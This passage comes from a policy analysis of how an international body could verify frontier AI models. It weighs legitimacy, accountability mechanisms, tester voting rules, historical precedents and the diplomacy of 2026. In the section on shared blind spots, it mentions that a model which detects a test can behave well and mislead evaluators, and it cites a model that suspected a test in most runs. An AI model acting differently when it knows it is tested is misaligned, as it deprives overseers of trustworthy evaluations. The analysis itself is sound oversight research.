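Someone must also interpret unclear results. If 6 percent of a data centre's computing power is unaccounted for, the cause may be a faulty meter or a secret training run. The parties need to agree beforehand how much uncertainty they will accept. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier first ask for an explanation and then conduct a focused investigation. If doubts remain, it could demand more intrusive checks, a temporary pause or partial penalties.

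Even a confirmed breach may not show who was responsible. In the Gulf example, the operator might have known about the forbidden run, or the American developer might have deceived it. Baker and colleagues would require operators and host governments to report suspected breaches, so failing to report one they should have noticed would count against them.

A fixed computer program cannot handle every such case, but a human investigator will remember some of what they see. An AI auditor might be a compromise, because the parties could erase its memory afterwards. They would first have to agree on a model that both trusted. GPT-6.2 Astra missed known violations in 19 percent of the transcripts that the AI Security Institute gave it, which suggests that the parties should not rely on an AI auditor alone.

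Some proposed devices could also stop chips from running forbidden work. Governments would then have less need for sanctions after a breach, but whoever controlled the devices could shut down another country's hospitals and businesses along with its AI laboratories. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. The parties could instead choose devices that only report what they find, leaving each government to decide how to respond.

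## What would make a verifier legitimate, and who would hold it to account?

Even with perfect equipment, somebody would still have to declare a model unsafe and expect others to act on that verdict. The verdict could cost a developer billions of dollars and take a useful product away from people in countries that had no part in the decision. Those people could reasonably ask why this body gets to decide, and what happens to it when it is wrong.

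### Being obeyed and having the right to decide

In June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide because the US government had ordered it to keep foreigners from using them. This shows that the government had power over the company, but not that it had any right to decide which models a hospital in Nairobi could use. The hospital never got a specific reason for the shutdown.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. Ruling includes making rules and penalizing violations. A verifier would be ruling if its "unsafe" verdict obliged its members to suspend a model, but hardly if it only published test scores.

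A verifier can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. Foreign regulators trusted the FAA's certificate for the 737 MAX more than it deserved. Citizens might distrust a careful and fair AI verifier if their governments told them that foreigners controlled it.

A verifier whose findings are final would need an unusual kind of trust, because Kenya would have to suspend a model without checking the verifier's finding. Buchanan and Keohane call a reason for doing this "content-independent", meaning that it doesn't depend on agreeing with the particular decision. A club member has such a reason to follow the club's rules, because she agreed to them when she joined.

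Agreement may not be the only source of such reasons. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* discusses the idea that people should defer to an institution if it helps them act on reasons they already have. Kenya already wants to keep intruders out of its hospitals' networks, so it should follow the verifier if it would make more mistakes by judging for itself. The argument is strong for hacking, where few countries have the expertise, but weak for medical advice in Swahili, which Kenyan doctors can judge better than a laboratory in London. A verifier could therefore have a good claim to authority on some subjects and none on others.

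### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane reject three simpler tests of legitimacy, including the consent of states. Many governments abuse their own citizens, so they can't confer a right to rule that they lack themselves. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto.

The consent of democracies counts for more than that of other states, and Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate without it. But a weak democracy may join only because staying out would be ruinous, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners, who can't vote for them. Global democracy would solve the problem of neglect in principle, but there is no worldwide political community to run it.

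They propose three criteria instead:

- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights. An AI verifier would fail if it kept passing the names of whistleblowers to a government that imprisoned them.
- Comparative benefit: it must do about as well as any feasible alternative. An AI verifier would have to compete with governments that accept each other's test results, so being better than nothing would not be enough.
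- Institutional integrity: its conduct must roughly match its own procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund enforced its lending standards less strictly on countries with powerful patrons. An AI verifier would fail in the same way if it went easier on developers from powerful states.

The more of these criteria an institution meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. A flawed institution may still deserve support if the alternatives are grim and it is willing to improve. An AI verifier would probably need that allowance in its early years, because its tests would be unreliable even if its staff were honest.

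Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets the criteria for legitimacy, but they can more easily see whether it withholds the information they need to judge. Buchanan and Keohane therefore presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently refuses to share that information. They also want institutions to justify controversial decisions in public and to let outsiders challenge the terms of their accountability, including who may hold them to account.

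This part of the standard is hard to apply to AI. Many of Buchanan and Keohane's examples are economic bodies, which can explain themselves without helping anyone build a weapon. An AI verifier that published all its evidence would be dangerous, but if it published none, outsiders couldn't tell it apart from a corrupt one.

### Who could punish a bad verdict?

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) say that accountability exists when some people have the right to hold others to a standard, judge whether they met it and penalise them if they didn't. People disagree about who has that right. Under the "delegation" model it belongs to those who gave an institution its power, and under the "participation" model it belongs to those whom its decisions affect.

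The two models explain why people disagree about whether the World Bank is accountable. Its officials think it is because they answer to the states that empowered them, while campaigners think it isn't because it doesn't answer to the poor people who live with its policies. Grant and Keohane conclude that such organisations are tightly controlled, but mainly by powerful states.

They identify seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics. The table applies them to an international AI verifier.

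| Mechanism | Who could penalise the verifier or its staff | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Its director, by dismissing a careless tester | The director may want the false result |
| Supervisory | Member states, by replacing the director or narrowing the mandate | States may punish an unwelcome truth |
| Fiscal | Funders, by withholding money | The largest funder may host the developer |
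| Legal | A court or tribunal, by cancelling a verdict or awarding damages | The verifier may have immunity |
| Market | Customers and insurers, by ignoring its certificates | They may learn of an error too late |
| Peer | Other testers, by refusing to work with it | They may share its mistakes |
| Public reputation | Researchers, journalists and the public | They depend on what it publishes |

Member states and funders have the most direct control, and they could easily misuse it. Grant and Keohane note that a judge's duties may include resisting the people who appointed her, and a verifier should be in a similar position. States could review its budget and leadership every few years, but they shouldn't be able to cut the budget or dismiss the director over a single finding. The drawback is that an incompetent director might keep the job until the next review.

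Private evaluators depend more on reputation. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned to stop Shell from disposing of the Brent Spar, an oil installation, in the North Sea. It alleged that 5,000 tons of oil were on board, and later admitted that this was a great overestimate. An independent marine certification body broadly confirmed Shell's much lower figure. But if METR wrongly accused a developer, nobody could show the mistake without similar access to the developer's models and records.

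Grant and Keohane argue that informal networks of officials are even harder to hold to account, because it is often unclear who gave them their powers. If the members of NAAIMES began to issue joint verdicts, a developer or foreign user would struggle to find anyone responsible for them. Officials with the same interests can collude against outsiders, so disagreement inside the network would offer some protection.

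### The case for one arbiter

A single arbiter would give everyone the same answer. A developer selling in a hundred countries could prepare for one examination, and a ministry without specialists would know which result to follow. Buchanan and Keohane consider such coordination one of the main benefits of global institutions, even when each member would have preferred a somewhat different institution.

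A single arbiter would also stop developers from shopping for a lenient tester. If American testers fail a model but its developer can get it certified elsewhere, the American result achieves little. Developers are more tempted to shop around if they pay the tester, as clients of many private evaluators would.

The most practical argument for one large institute over several small ones is expertise. Ten national institutes with 20 specialists each might all lack anyone who understands a new kind of attack. An institute with 200 specialists would be more likely to have someone who does, and could afford more computing power for long tests.

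### The case against one arbiter

Concentrating the expertise also makes the arbiter worth capturing, because a developer, government or intelligence service could affect the verdict everywhere by influencing one institution. The arbiter's staff would also come from a small profession in which many people hope to work for the developers later.

Honest mistakes by a sole arbiter would spread just as far. After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA still told other regulators that the aircraft was airworthy, and China grounded it anyway. If the FAA had been the world's only arbiter, Chinese regulators would have had to wait for it to reverse its decision. A developer wrongly accused by a sole arbiter would also have to wait for it to correct itself, because no higher body could hear an appeal.

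Another question is whose values the arbiter would apply. In *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), Digital Watch's record of a panel discussion, Kyoto law professor Hiroki Hibuka thinks the public should debate how many deaths from self-driving cars are acceptable. Even the choice of test is political, because a car's accident rate may be very different on a straight highway than in a complicated city.

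Countries disagree even more about what a chatbot may say. China's registration test covers violations of "core socialist values", which few other governments would want a global body to enforce. The objection is much weaker if the arbiter only measures what models do, or rules only on dangers that nearly every government recognises, such as help with nerve agents. Limiting what the arbiter covers would do much less to prevent capture or error.

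Shana Mansbach of Fathom, who was on the same panel, expects competition between licensed verifiers to keep their tests up to date. Competition might work better than a monopoly that has no reason to improve. But the verifiers would also compete for developers' business, and some might attract it by being lenient.

### What a second and third tester would add

Suppose a tester misses 10 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. These figures are invented, but combining testers would have a similar effect with other figures. If three such testers make their mistakes independently, their combined error rates depend on how they combine their votes.

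| Rule | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One tester decides | 10% | 5% |
| Three testers, and any one may object | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Three testers, decision by majority | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Three testers, and the developer needs only one pass | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Suppose three testers each miss 10 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5 percent of safe ones, their errors are independent, and any one of them can block a model. A dangerous model then gets through only if all three miss it, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. The chance that at least one tester blocks a safe model is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent.

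Under majority rule, a dangerous model gets through if at least two testers miss it. The chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent. The same calculation for false alarms gives 0.7 percent. Majority rule therefore produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single tester, but it takes three times as much work.

The last row of the table shows that when developers can shop around among three competent testers, almost three times as many dangerous models get through as with one tester.

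Suppose 1,000 models are tested and 20 of them are dangerous. A single tester would let 2 dangerous models through and wrongly block 49 safe ones. If three testers decided by majority vote, they would let through an average of 0.6 dangerous models and wrongly block 7 safe ones. If any one of the three could block a model, almost no dangerous models would get through, but about 140 safe ones would be blocked.

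The right voting rule depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Majority rule looks sensible for a closed model that the developer can withdraw. Nobody can recall open weights, so letting any single tester block them may be worth the false alarms. But only a few testers can have that power, because if all ten members of NAAIMES had it, they would wrongly block 40 percent of safe models.

All these gains depend on the testers making different mistakes. If all three run the same test and make the same mistakes, they will miss 10 percent of dangerous models and wrongly stop 5 percent of safe ones, just as one tester would. If half of each tester's misses come from a shared blind spot, such as an attack nobody has thought of, at least 5 percent of dangerous models will get through regardless of how many testers there are or how they vote.

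Government testers could share blind spots because they are writing common guidance and may use the same AI model to judge answers. A model that behaves well because it detects a test could mislead all of them. In the British evaluation, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85 percent of runs. Institutes in three countries would therefore add little by running the same benchmark. They would add more if one ran the benchmark, another attacked the safeguards and a third examined the model's internal workings.

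### American spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) looked for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its banned missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM relied heavily on experts and equipment from governments, and the United States took advantage of this.

UNSCOM's monitoring system eventually covered more than 300 sites. At first, inspectors drove to the sites to collect the video tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas inside to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops.

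The messages had little to do with banned weapons, and the United States told neither of UNSCOM's successive heads, Rolf Ekeus and Richard Butler, about them. According to Gellman's sources, American officials had considered the risk that discovery would discredit international arms control and decided it was worth taking.

Gellman relied on documents and unnamed US government employees, and the State Department would neither confirm nor deny the story. Ekeus doubted it, because Iraqi technicians were "dismantling these stations all the time" and should have found the antennas. If Gellman was right, the technicians missed them. The same could happen under the proposal that rival states build monitoring devices together and take samples apart, because a country can inspect a device and still not recognise what is wrong with it.

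UNSCOM's leaders knew that a separate American operation was intercepting Iraqi radio traffic. The United States gave them the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Press reports at the time said that intelligence gathered through UNSCOM's work helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes.

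Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998, months before the spying reports appeared, so the reports were not the only reason the inspections ended. Arms Control Today's *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* attributes the commission's end to Iraq's refusal to cooperate and a growing split in the Security Council. But the reports gave Iraq evidence for its long-standing allegation that the inspectors were a cover for espionage. Some officials also feared that the affair could endanger other UN disarmament work, as Crossette (1999) reported in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*.

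UNSCOM's leaders could do little about a government that lent them staff but kept control of those staff. Gellman recounts that the commission's director of operations, an American colonel, clashed repeatedly with the relays' chief designer over how little the designer disclosed. Washington eventually recalled the colonel. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that in March 1999 a UN panel recommended using the UN's own employees as inspectors wherever possible.

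An AI verifier would face the same difficulty, because most people who know how to test frontier models live in the countries that build them. If the verifier employed these people directly, it could at least dismiss them, but an intelligence service could still recruit them. A frontier developer's weights would also be more valuable than the Iraqi army's radio traffic.

### The UN's immunity after the Haiti cholera outbreak

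In October 2010, UN peacekeepers arrived in Haiti from Nepal, where cholera was spreading. A contractor emptied their camp's waste tanks, and sewage got into a stream that flows into the Artibonite, a major river. By May 2016, the UN had counted 9,145 deaths and 779,212 infections. Alston (2016), an independent expert appointed by the UN's Human Rights Council, concluded in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* that the UN was clearly responsible.

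A treaty protects the UN from lawsuits in national courts unless it waives its immunity. In return, the treaty obliges the UN to provide other ways of settling private disputes. Its agreement with Haiti also called for a standing claims commission, according to *Access to Justice for Victims of Cholera in Haiti*. But the UN rejected the victims' claims and refused to set up a procedure to hear them. Alston criticised the UN for basing this refusal on a legal opinion that it never published.

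Victims then sued in New York. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled that the UN's immunity did not depend on whether it had provided another way to settle claims. The victims therefore could not take the UN to court even if it had failed in its obligation to provide one.

Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised that December, saying "We simply did not do enough", as quoted in UN News' *UN's Ban apologizes to people of Haiti* (2016). He asked governments for about $400 million over two years, according to the United Nations' *Remarks to the General Assembly on a New Approach to Address Cholera*. UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) shows that donors had given the UN's cholera trust fund $21.9 million by the end of 2025, nearly half of it from the US aid agency, and that the fund had 56 cents left. The fund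 received only about 5 percent of what Ban had requested, though money may have reached Haiti in other ways.

Other UN experts blamed many of the shortcomings on the UN's decision to admit moral but not legal responsibility. They said that asking for charity is "entirely different from payments linked to a legal obligation" (Harvard Human Rights Clinic, *Clinic complaint prompts UN experts to urge justice for Haiti cholera epidemic*).

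An AI verifier would need some immunity too. Without it, a developer could sue over every unfavourable verdict, and a government could use its own courts to punish the verifier for criticising a national champion. But Haiti shows why founding states should create and fund a claims tribunal before the verifier issues its first verdict. The verifier should not be able to decide which claims the tribunal hears. Alston argued that the UN could have accepted claims without weakening its immunity from suit, and that refusing them endangered that immunity by encouraging national courts to reconsider it.

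### Countries that use AI but build little of it

Most governments that would rely on an AI verifier host no frontier developer. Under the delegation model they would have little say, because the money, staff and access would come from elsewhere. Critics already complain that a few rich members set the FATF's rules while others bear most of the penalties. NAAIMES has only one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America.

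Giving every country an equal vote would correct this, but it would let governments with no experience of frontier AI overrule those with the most. It would also give a repressive government the same say as a democratic one. Important decisions could instead require two majorities, one among the countries that host developers and one among the rest. Neither group could then impose rules on the other, but either could block new ones, and a stalemate would leave old standards in force while models improved.

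Votes on a board may matter less than some narrower rights. Kenya, for example, could have the right to request a test in Swahili, send a specialist to read the logs and appeal a favourable finding. A country could use these rights without winning a vote. They would take up some of the verifier's staff time, and each visiting specialist would be another person who might leak a secret.

Representatives on the verifier's governing body speak for governments, which may be little help to a journalist whose government uses AI to monitor her. Campaign groups could speak for her, but Grant and Keohane note that few such groups have clear procedures for answering to anyone except their members and donors. The verifier could accept evidence from both governments and campaign groups without assuming that either represents everyone affected.

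Countries could also share the technical work while each making its own decisions. In *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, Buckley, Byrne and colleagues propose a global foundation that would maintain common identifiers and a common format for information about AI systems. Each country's AI office would choose which measurements to require and which to publish. For example, Brazil could require a test for racial discrimination in hiring software, while another country could list the same software without requiring that test.

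This framework would avoid imposing one set of values and could begin before countries agreed on policy. But many of the proposed tests are automated question-and-answer sessions that reveal nothing about a model's internal workings. They suit hiring software better than a model that might help someone attack a power grid. To verify that kind of model, smaller countries would still depend on whoever had deep access to it.

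### What the remedies would cost

Appeals can correct wrong verdicts, but a badly designed appeals process would make the verifier too lenient. Suppose a verifier wrongly stops 5 percent of safe models and lets through 10 percent of dangerous ones. Suppose also that only developers can appeal, and that each appeal is a new test by another team with the same error rates. The share of safe models wrongly stopped falls to 0.25 percent. But the second team also clears a tenth of the dangerous models that the first team caught, so the share of dangerous models that get through rises to 19 percent.

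An appeal panel should therefore look for a specific mistake, such as a faulty log or the wrong version of the model. It shouldn't dismiss a demonstrated danger because a second team failed to reproduce it. Countries where people use the model should be able to appeal too. Somebody has to bear the risk while the panel decides. A closed model could stay suspended for a few weeks at the developer's expense, but the release of open weights would have to wait for the decision.

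Published reasons would help outsiders judge the verifier, but they could also help attackers. The verifier could publish the model's version, the types of test, the access it had and any dissenting opinions, and put details of successful attacks in a confidential annex. An outside panel would need to decide what belonged in the annex. No such panel reviewed Anthropic's redactions of METR's report. The verifier could nearly always publish its legal reasoning, which seldom reveals how to carry out an attack. The UN failed to publish its legal reasoning over Haiti.

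Separating standard-setting from testing would leave political decisions to a body that represents governments. The testers would report what a model did, and the standards body would decide how much risk was too much, much as IAEA inspectors report to a Board that rules on non-compliance. The testers would then have less reason to adjust a measurement to get the verdict they wanted. But governments could take months to agree on a limit for a danger that testers had just discovered, so the testers would need the power to issue a temporary warning that expired on a set date unless the governments renewed it.

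Peer review would be best at catching carelessness. Outside experts could read a sample of the verifier's logs and repeat some of its tests each year. They might miss assumptions the whole profession shares, and might go easy on colleagues who will review them next. A reviewer from a rival country would have more reason to find fault, but developers would be least willing to show their models to such a reviewer.

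Rotating testers regularly would make it harder for them to grow close to a developer, but it would also expose developers' secrets to more people. If a verifier has 100 staff and each serves for three years, more than 300 people will have worked there in a decade, and many of them will go on to work for developers. The verifier could move testers between developers instead of replacing them, but each tester would then learn several competitors' secrets. Longer contracts and a paid waiting period before joining a developer seem better, though they would make recruitment more expensive.

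Liability would give the verifier a financial reason to be careful, but the threat of lawsuits could also distort its judgment. Developers can afford better lawyers than most victims can, so if both can sue, a verifier that fears being sued will worry more about wrongly stopping a model than about wrongly clearing one. A tribunal could reduce this imbalance by offering developers only a quick correction of the verdict, with damages only if the verifier acted in bad faith.

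Victims would need compensation as well as a correction. Mansbach proposes that the law presume a developer took proper care if its product passed verification, though a victim could try to prove otherwise. If the verifier also had immunity, a victim in Nairobi might have nobody to sue. Developers could instead pay into a fund before release, and an independent panel could use it to compensate victims without proof of negligence. The panel would still have to establish that the model had caused the harm. Scientists could match the cholera in Haiti to a strain found in Nepal, but someone who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network may leave no evidence of which model it was.

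## Would the states that host the leading developers accept an outside verifier?

The United States and China host nearly all the leading AI developers, so an outside verifier would need both to at least tolerate it. In the autumn of 2026 other governments called for independent checks on frontier models in two published texts, and neither country signed either one. Yet both already let international inspectors into some of their chemical plants and nuclear facilities, and in September they agreed to talk about AI risks with each other. Their objections depend a good deal on who would do the checking and who else would see the results.

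### The call for an international institution

Twenty countries and the European Commission made the more ambitious request on 21 September 2026. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks for three things:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
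2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get evaluations they trust.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The third request leaves most of the design open. An institution could "enable" verification by sending its own inspectors, accrediting other inspectors, or just running a secure data centre where rivals test each other's models. The text assigns it no role in enforcing standards or settling disputes between testers. The first request also has a gap because it is addressed to companies, but only governments can make testing "mandatory".

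Norway and Finland head the list of signatories, which also includes Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. The statement remained open for endorsement, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, counted one more country. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

Among the states that matter to the hypothetical American developer, Ireland and Kenya are in favour, as are Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, two Gulf states that might host its data centre. Brazil was not on the launch list, although its president called for AI regulation at the UN the next day. The most important missing signature is that of the United States, because the developer's staff and test records are there.

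The Commission gave up less by signing the call than it might seem, because the EU can already order an evaluation of a foreign developer's model under the AI Act. An international institution would mostly extend that power to others. It is harder to tell whether the EU would let an outside body's finding replace its own, and the call doesn't cover this.

### What Paris added and left out

Seven weeks later, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Both governments and companies signed it. It is more detailed than the September call but doesn't propose an international institution. The signatories agreed only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents.

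The text published by the Government of the Netherlands contains some promises with few qualifications. Developers commit to having a way to shut down any model within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers. All parties agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in a public repository.

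The Paris Call's promise about outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". In September, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld new models from the British institute because the White House had asked to test them first. They could do so again without breaking the Paris Call, since a company could describe the White House's request as an existing arrangement.

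The text also ties safety standards to those that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. An American company therefore promises to follow American standards, most of which are voluntary.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA says the declaration has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc adds that it sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair, since the text has no deadlines or penalties and gives nobody the job of checking whether signatories act. But outsiders can at least look for a public repository. If it is still empty when the G20 meets in Manchester, they will have reason to doubt the rest of the declaration.

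Stanciuc lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government lists nine of each. The table uses the Dutch list for Paris and the launch list for September.

| Country | Why it matters to a verifier | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most of the leading closed models | No | No |
| China | The strongest open-weight models | No | No |
| Britain | A large government testing institute | No | Yes |
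| France | Mistral, a European developer | No | Yes |
| Japan | Chip-making materials and equipment | No | Yes |
| Netherlands | Machines for making advanced chips | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Optics for those machines | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Large data centres | Yes | No |
| Kenya | The African member of the testing network | Yes | No |

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but the US government did not sign the text, which accepts the principle of independent evaluation. Google and Meta did not sign either, but three other large American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, did.

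### Britain's attempt to mediate

Britain wants its G20 presidency in 2027 to produce a third agreement, the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office lists three guardrails besides checks by independent experts. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents. The public must be able to trust that AI is used for good purposes, such as medicine, and kept out of the hands of bad actors.

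None of these mentions an institution. That may help, because the G20 normally works by consensus and both the United States and China are members. Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a report in The Economist, says the Manchester summit will be held on 27 and 28 November 2027. It says Britain hopes its institute's research will help it mediate between the two powers. Burnham admits that finding controls both would accept will not be easy.

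Britain did not sign the September call, perhaps because it wants to mediate between the two powers and one of them has denounced the call. Britain now risks ending up with a compact worded so generally that both powers can sign it and carry on as before. The phrase "independent experts can check" could describe a foreign inspector or the American accord's evaluators, whom the developers choose. One test of the compact will be whether it specifies who appoints the experts and who may read their findings.

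Before that, the G20's leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026). The hosts have shown little interest in discussing new oversight. Unnamed sources told Patrick in July that the United States had thinned out the agenda and saw the summit mainly as an occasion for Trump and Xi to meet (*G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026).

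Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, also reports that American officials planned to ask G20 members not to create new institutions for governing AI at a preparatory meeting in North Carolina on 1 September. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The G20 cannot create a regulator, but governments cite its language when they act at home, so Britain's job would be harder in 2027 if the Miami communiqué opposed new oversight bodies.

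Barker (2026) suggests in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the prime minister's timetable could shift dramatically. It would have to move earlier to be much use, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months and Manchester is almost a year away.

### Why the United States refuses

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not hold back AI, which he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The government would instead watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

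Trump's meaning of "globalist" is clearer in the rest of the speech than in the passage on AI. Griffing (2026) quotes the speech at length in *‘Craven Hypocrites!’ Trump Rages at UN Officials in Wild UN Speech*. Trump said "There is no global government", and he attacked the International Maritime Organization for trying to set a carbon tax on shipping and the International Criminal Court for investigating Americans when, he said, it has "no jurisdiction over us".

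Governments had negotiated the shipping charge openly for years, so Trump was wrong to call it secret. But his example supports a reasonable worry that a verifier could expand beyond its original purpose. The IMO began with ship safety and later took up carbon pricing. A verifier created to test whether models help people make nerve agents might also start judging their political bias or electricity use, and a government that had already opened its laboratories would find it awkward to leave. The founding states could address this by listing the verifier's subjects in its charter and requiring every member's consent to add one.

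A second argument is that a modest domestic promise now is better than a strong treaty that arrives after the danger. Six companies signed the White House accord one week after the speech, while an international body would take years. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA, and the agency opened in 1957. That wait was nearly as long as the four years ChatGPT has existed.

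This is a good argument for having an accord, but it doesn't rule out also having an international verifier, since nobody has asked the United States to wait for one before acting at home. Nor does it explain why Washington doesn't want other countries to build anything. The accord also doesn't cover Chinese developers or foreign users, the people an international arrangement would be for.

Some leaders of AI companies want more oversight than President Trump does. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked developers to slow down how fast they improve their models and to give independent evaluators complete access. Roytburg reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him publicly, while Jensen Huang called the fears overblown. Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" and hinted at his government's criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Developers who wanted an outside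 verifier would therefore need the government to permit it, or at least not to interfere.

The United States allows more outside scrutiny in practice than the speech suggests. It accepts reviews by the Financial Action Task Force, and international inspectors visit privately owned American chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the country joined in 1997. Under conditions Congress attached to that treaty, the president may refuse an inspection that threatens national security, and inspectors may not send samples abroad for analysis.

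An AI agreement could copy both conditions. Confidential tests could run on American soil, with only the agreed answer leaving the country. But a presidential veto would be more damaging for AI than for chemicals, because almost any frontier model has military uses, and a president could invoke national security for all of them. The agreement could require the verifier to publish each refusal, so that other countries would at least know which models it had not checked.

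### What China says it wants

China talks about international AI governance much more warmly than the United States does. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China supported discussions at the UN on an institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to host in Shanghai. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

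It is striking that China did not sign a call for the kind of UN discussion it had supported three years earlier. Its own proposals suggest a reason. The organisation Li described would help countries share technology, narrow the gap between rich and poor, and coordinate their rules. These aims appeal to governments that use AI but build little of it, and none requires a Chinese developer to let outsiders inspect its systems. China's 2023 initiative also objected to exclusive groups and to "unilateral coercive measures", by which it mainly means American export controls.

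Those controls make verification harder for China to accept. Most serious proposals start by counting advanced chips. The United States would learn from an honest Chinese declaration how many restricted chips China had obtained and where they were, and American officials could use that information to close the remaining gaps in the controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter restrictions. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that the new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including those abroad. As long as such controls exist, Beijing will see an inspectorate that counts chips as an enforcement arm of the US Commerce Department.

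China might find checks on models easier to accept than checks on hardware. It already runs compulsory assessments at home, and Moonshot would lose few secrets if an international body published a report on a model whose weights anyone can download. Reports on open models would not help verify models that Chinese developers keep private, or military projects.

### What the UN's new bodies may do

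The General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, and neither can verify anything.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. Yoshua Bengio is one of its two chairs. The panel is separate from the Scientific Advisory Board, which wrote the brief on verification. It reviews existing research and reports each year on AI's risks, benefits and effects, but it does not cover military AI. Its reports may inform policy but may not tell governments what to do. The panel has no right to test a model or demand a developer's records.

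The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which governments, companies and others compare what they are doing. The UN General Assembly planned the first for Geneva in 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The chairs write a non-binding summary of the discussion.

The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, even though the panel did not expose any American company to inspection. The vote suggests that better safeguards for trade secrets would not by themselves win over the current administration.

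The panel, with members from both American and Chinese institutions, could still help a future verifier by saying which tests the research supports. Governments would be free to ignore its conclusions, but two laboratories arguing about a method would have a shared reference.

On the day of Trump's speech, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and said that the countries leading the technology must share information about new dangers, Xinhua reported. A new General Assembly resolution could give one of the existing bodies that task, but the resolution could not oblige a state to cooperate. Only the Security Council can do that, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

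### A group of willing states

The first route would leave the two leaders out for now. Every member of the international testing network except South Korea and the United States has signed at least one of the two calls, according to the lists published in September and November. Together, the members that signed have testers, money and a large market.

Money would not be the main obstacle. The British institute spends about $80 million a year, judging by the comparison with CAISI's budget. Twenty countries could pay for a second institute of that size by contributing $4 million each a year.

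The group would have three kinds of leverage over developers outside it, none of them decisive:

- **Markets.** Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024. A company would find it harder to give up Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia as well, if they all demanded the same evaluation. But Trump threatened in 2025 to put tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, and each government would have to decide how much trade it would risk for a test report.
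- **Chip-making equipment.** The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it gets their mirrors from Germany. It also gets parts from the United States, so Washington could retaliate against the machines themselves. An export ban would in any case work slowly, because chip factories would keep using the machines they have.
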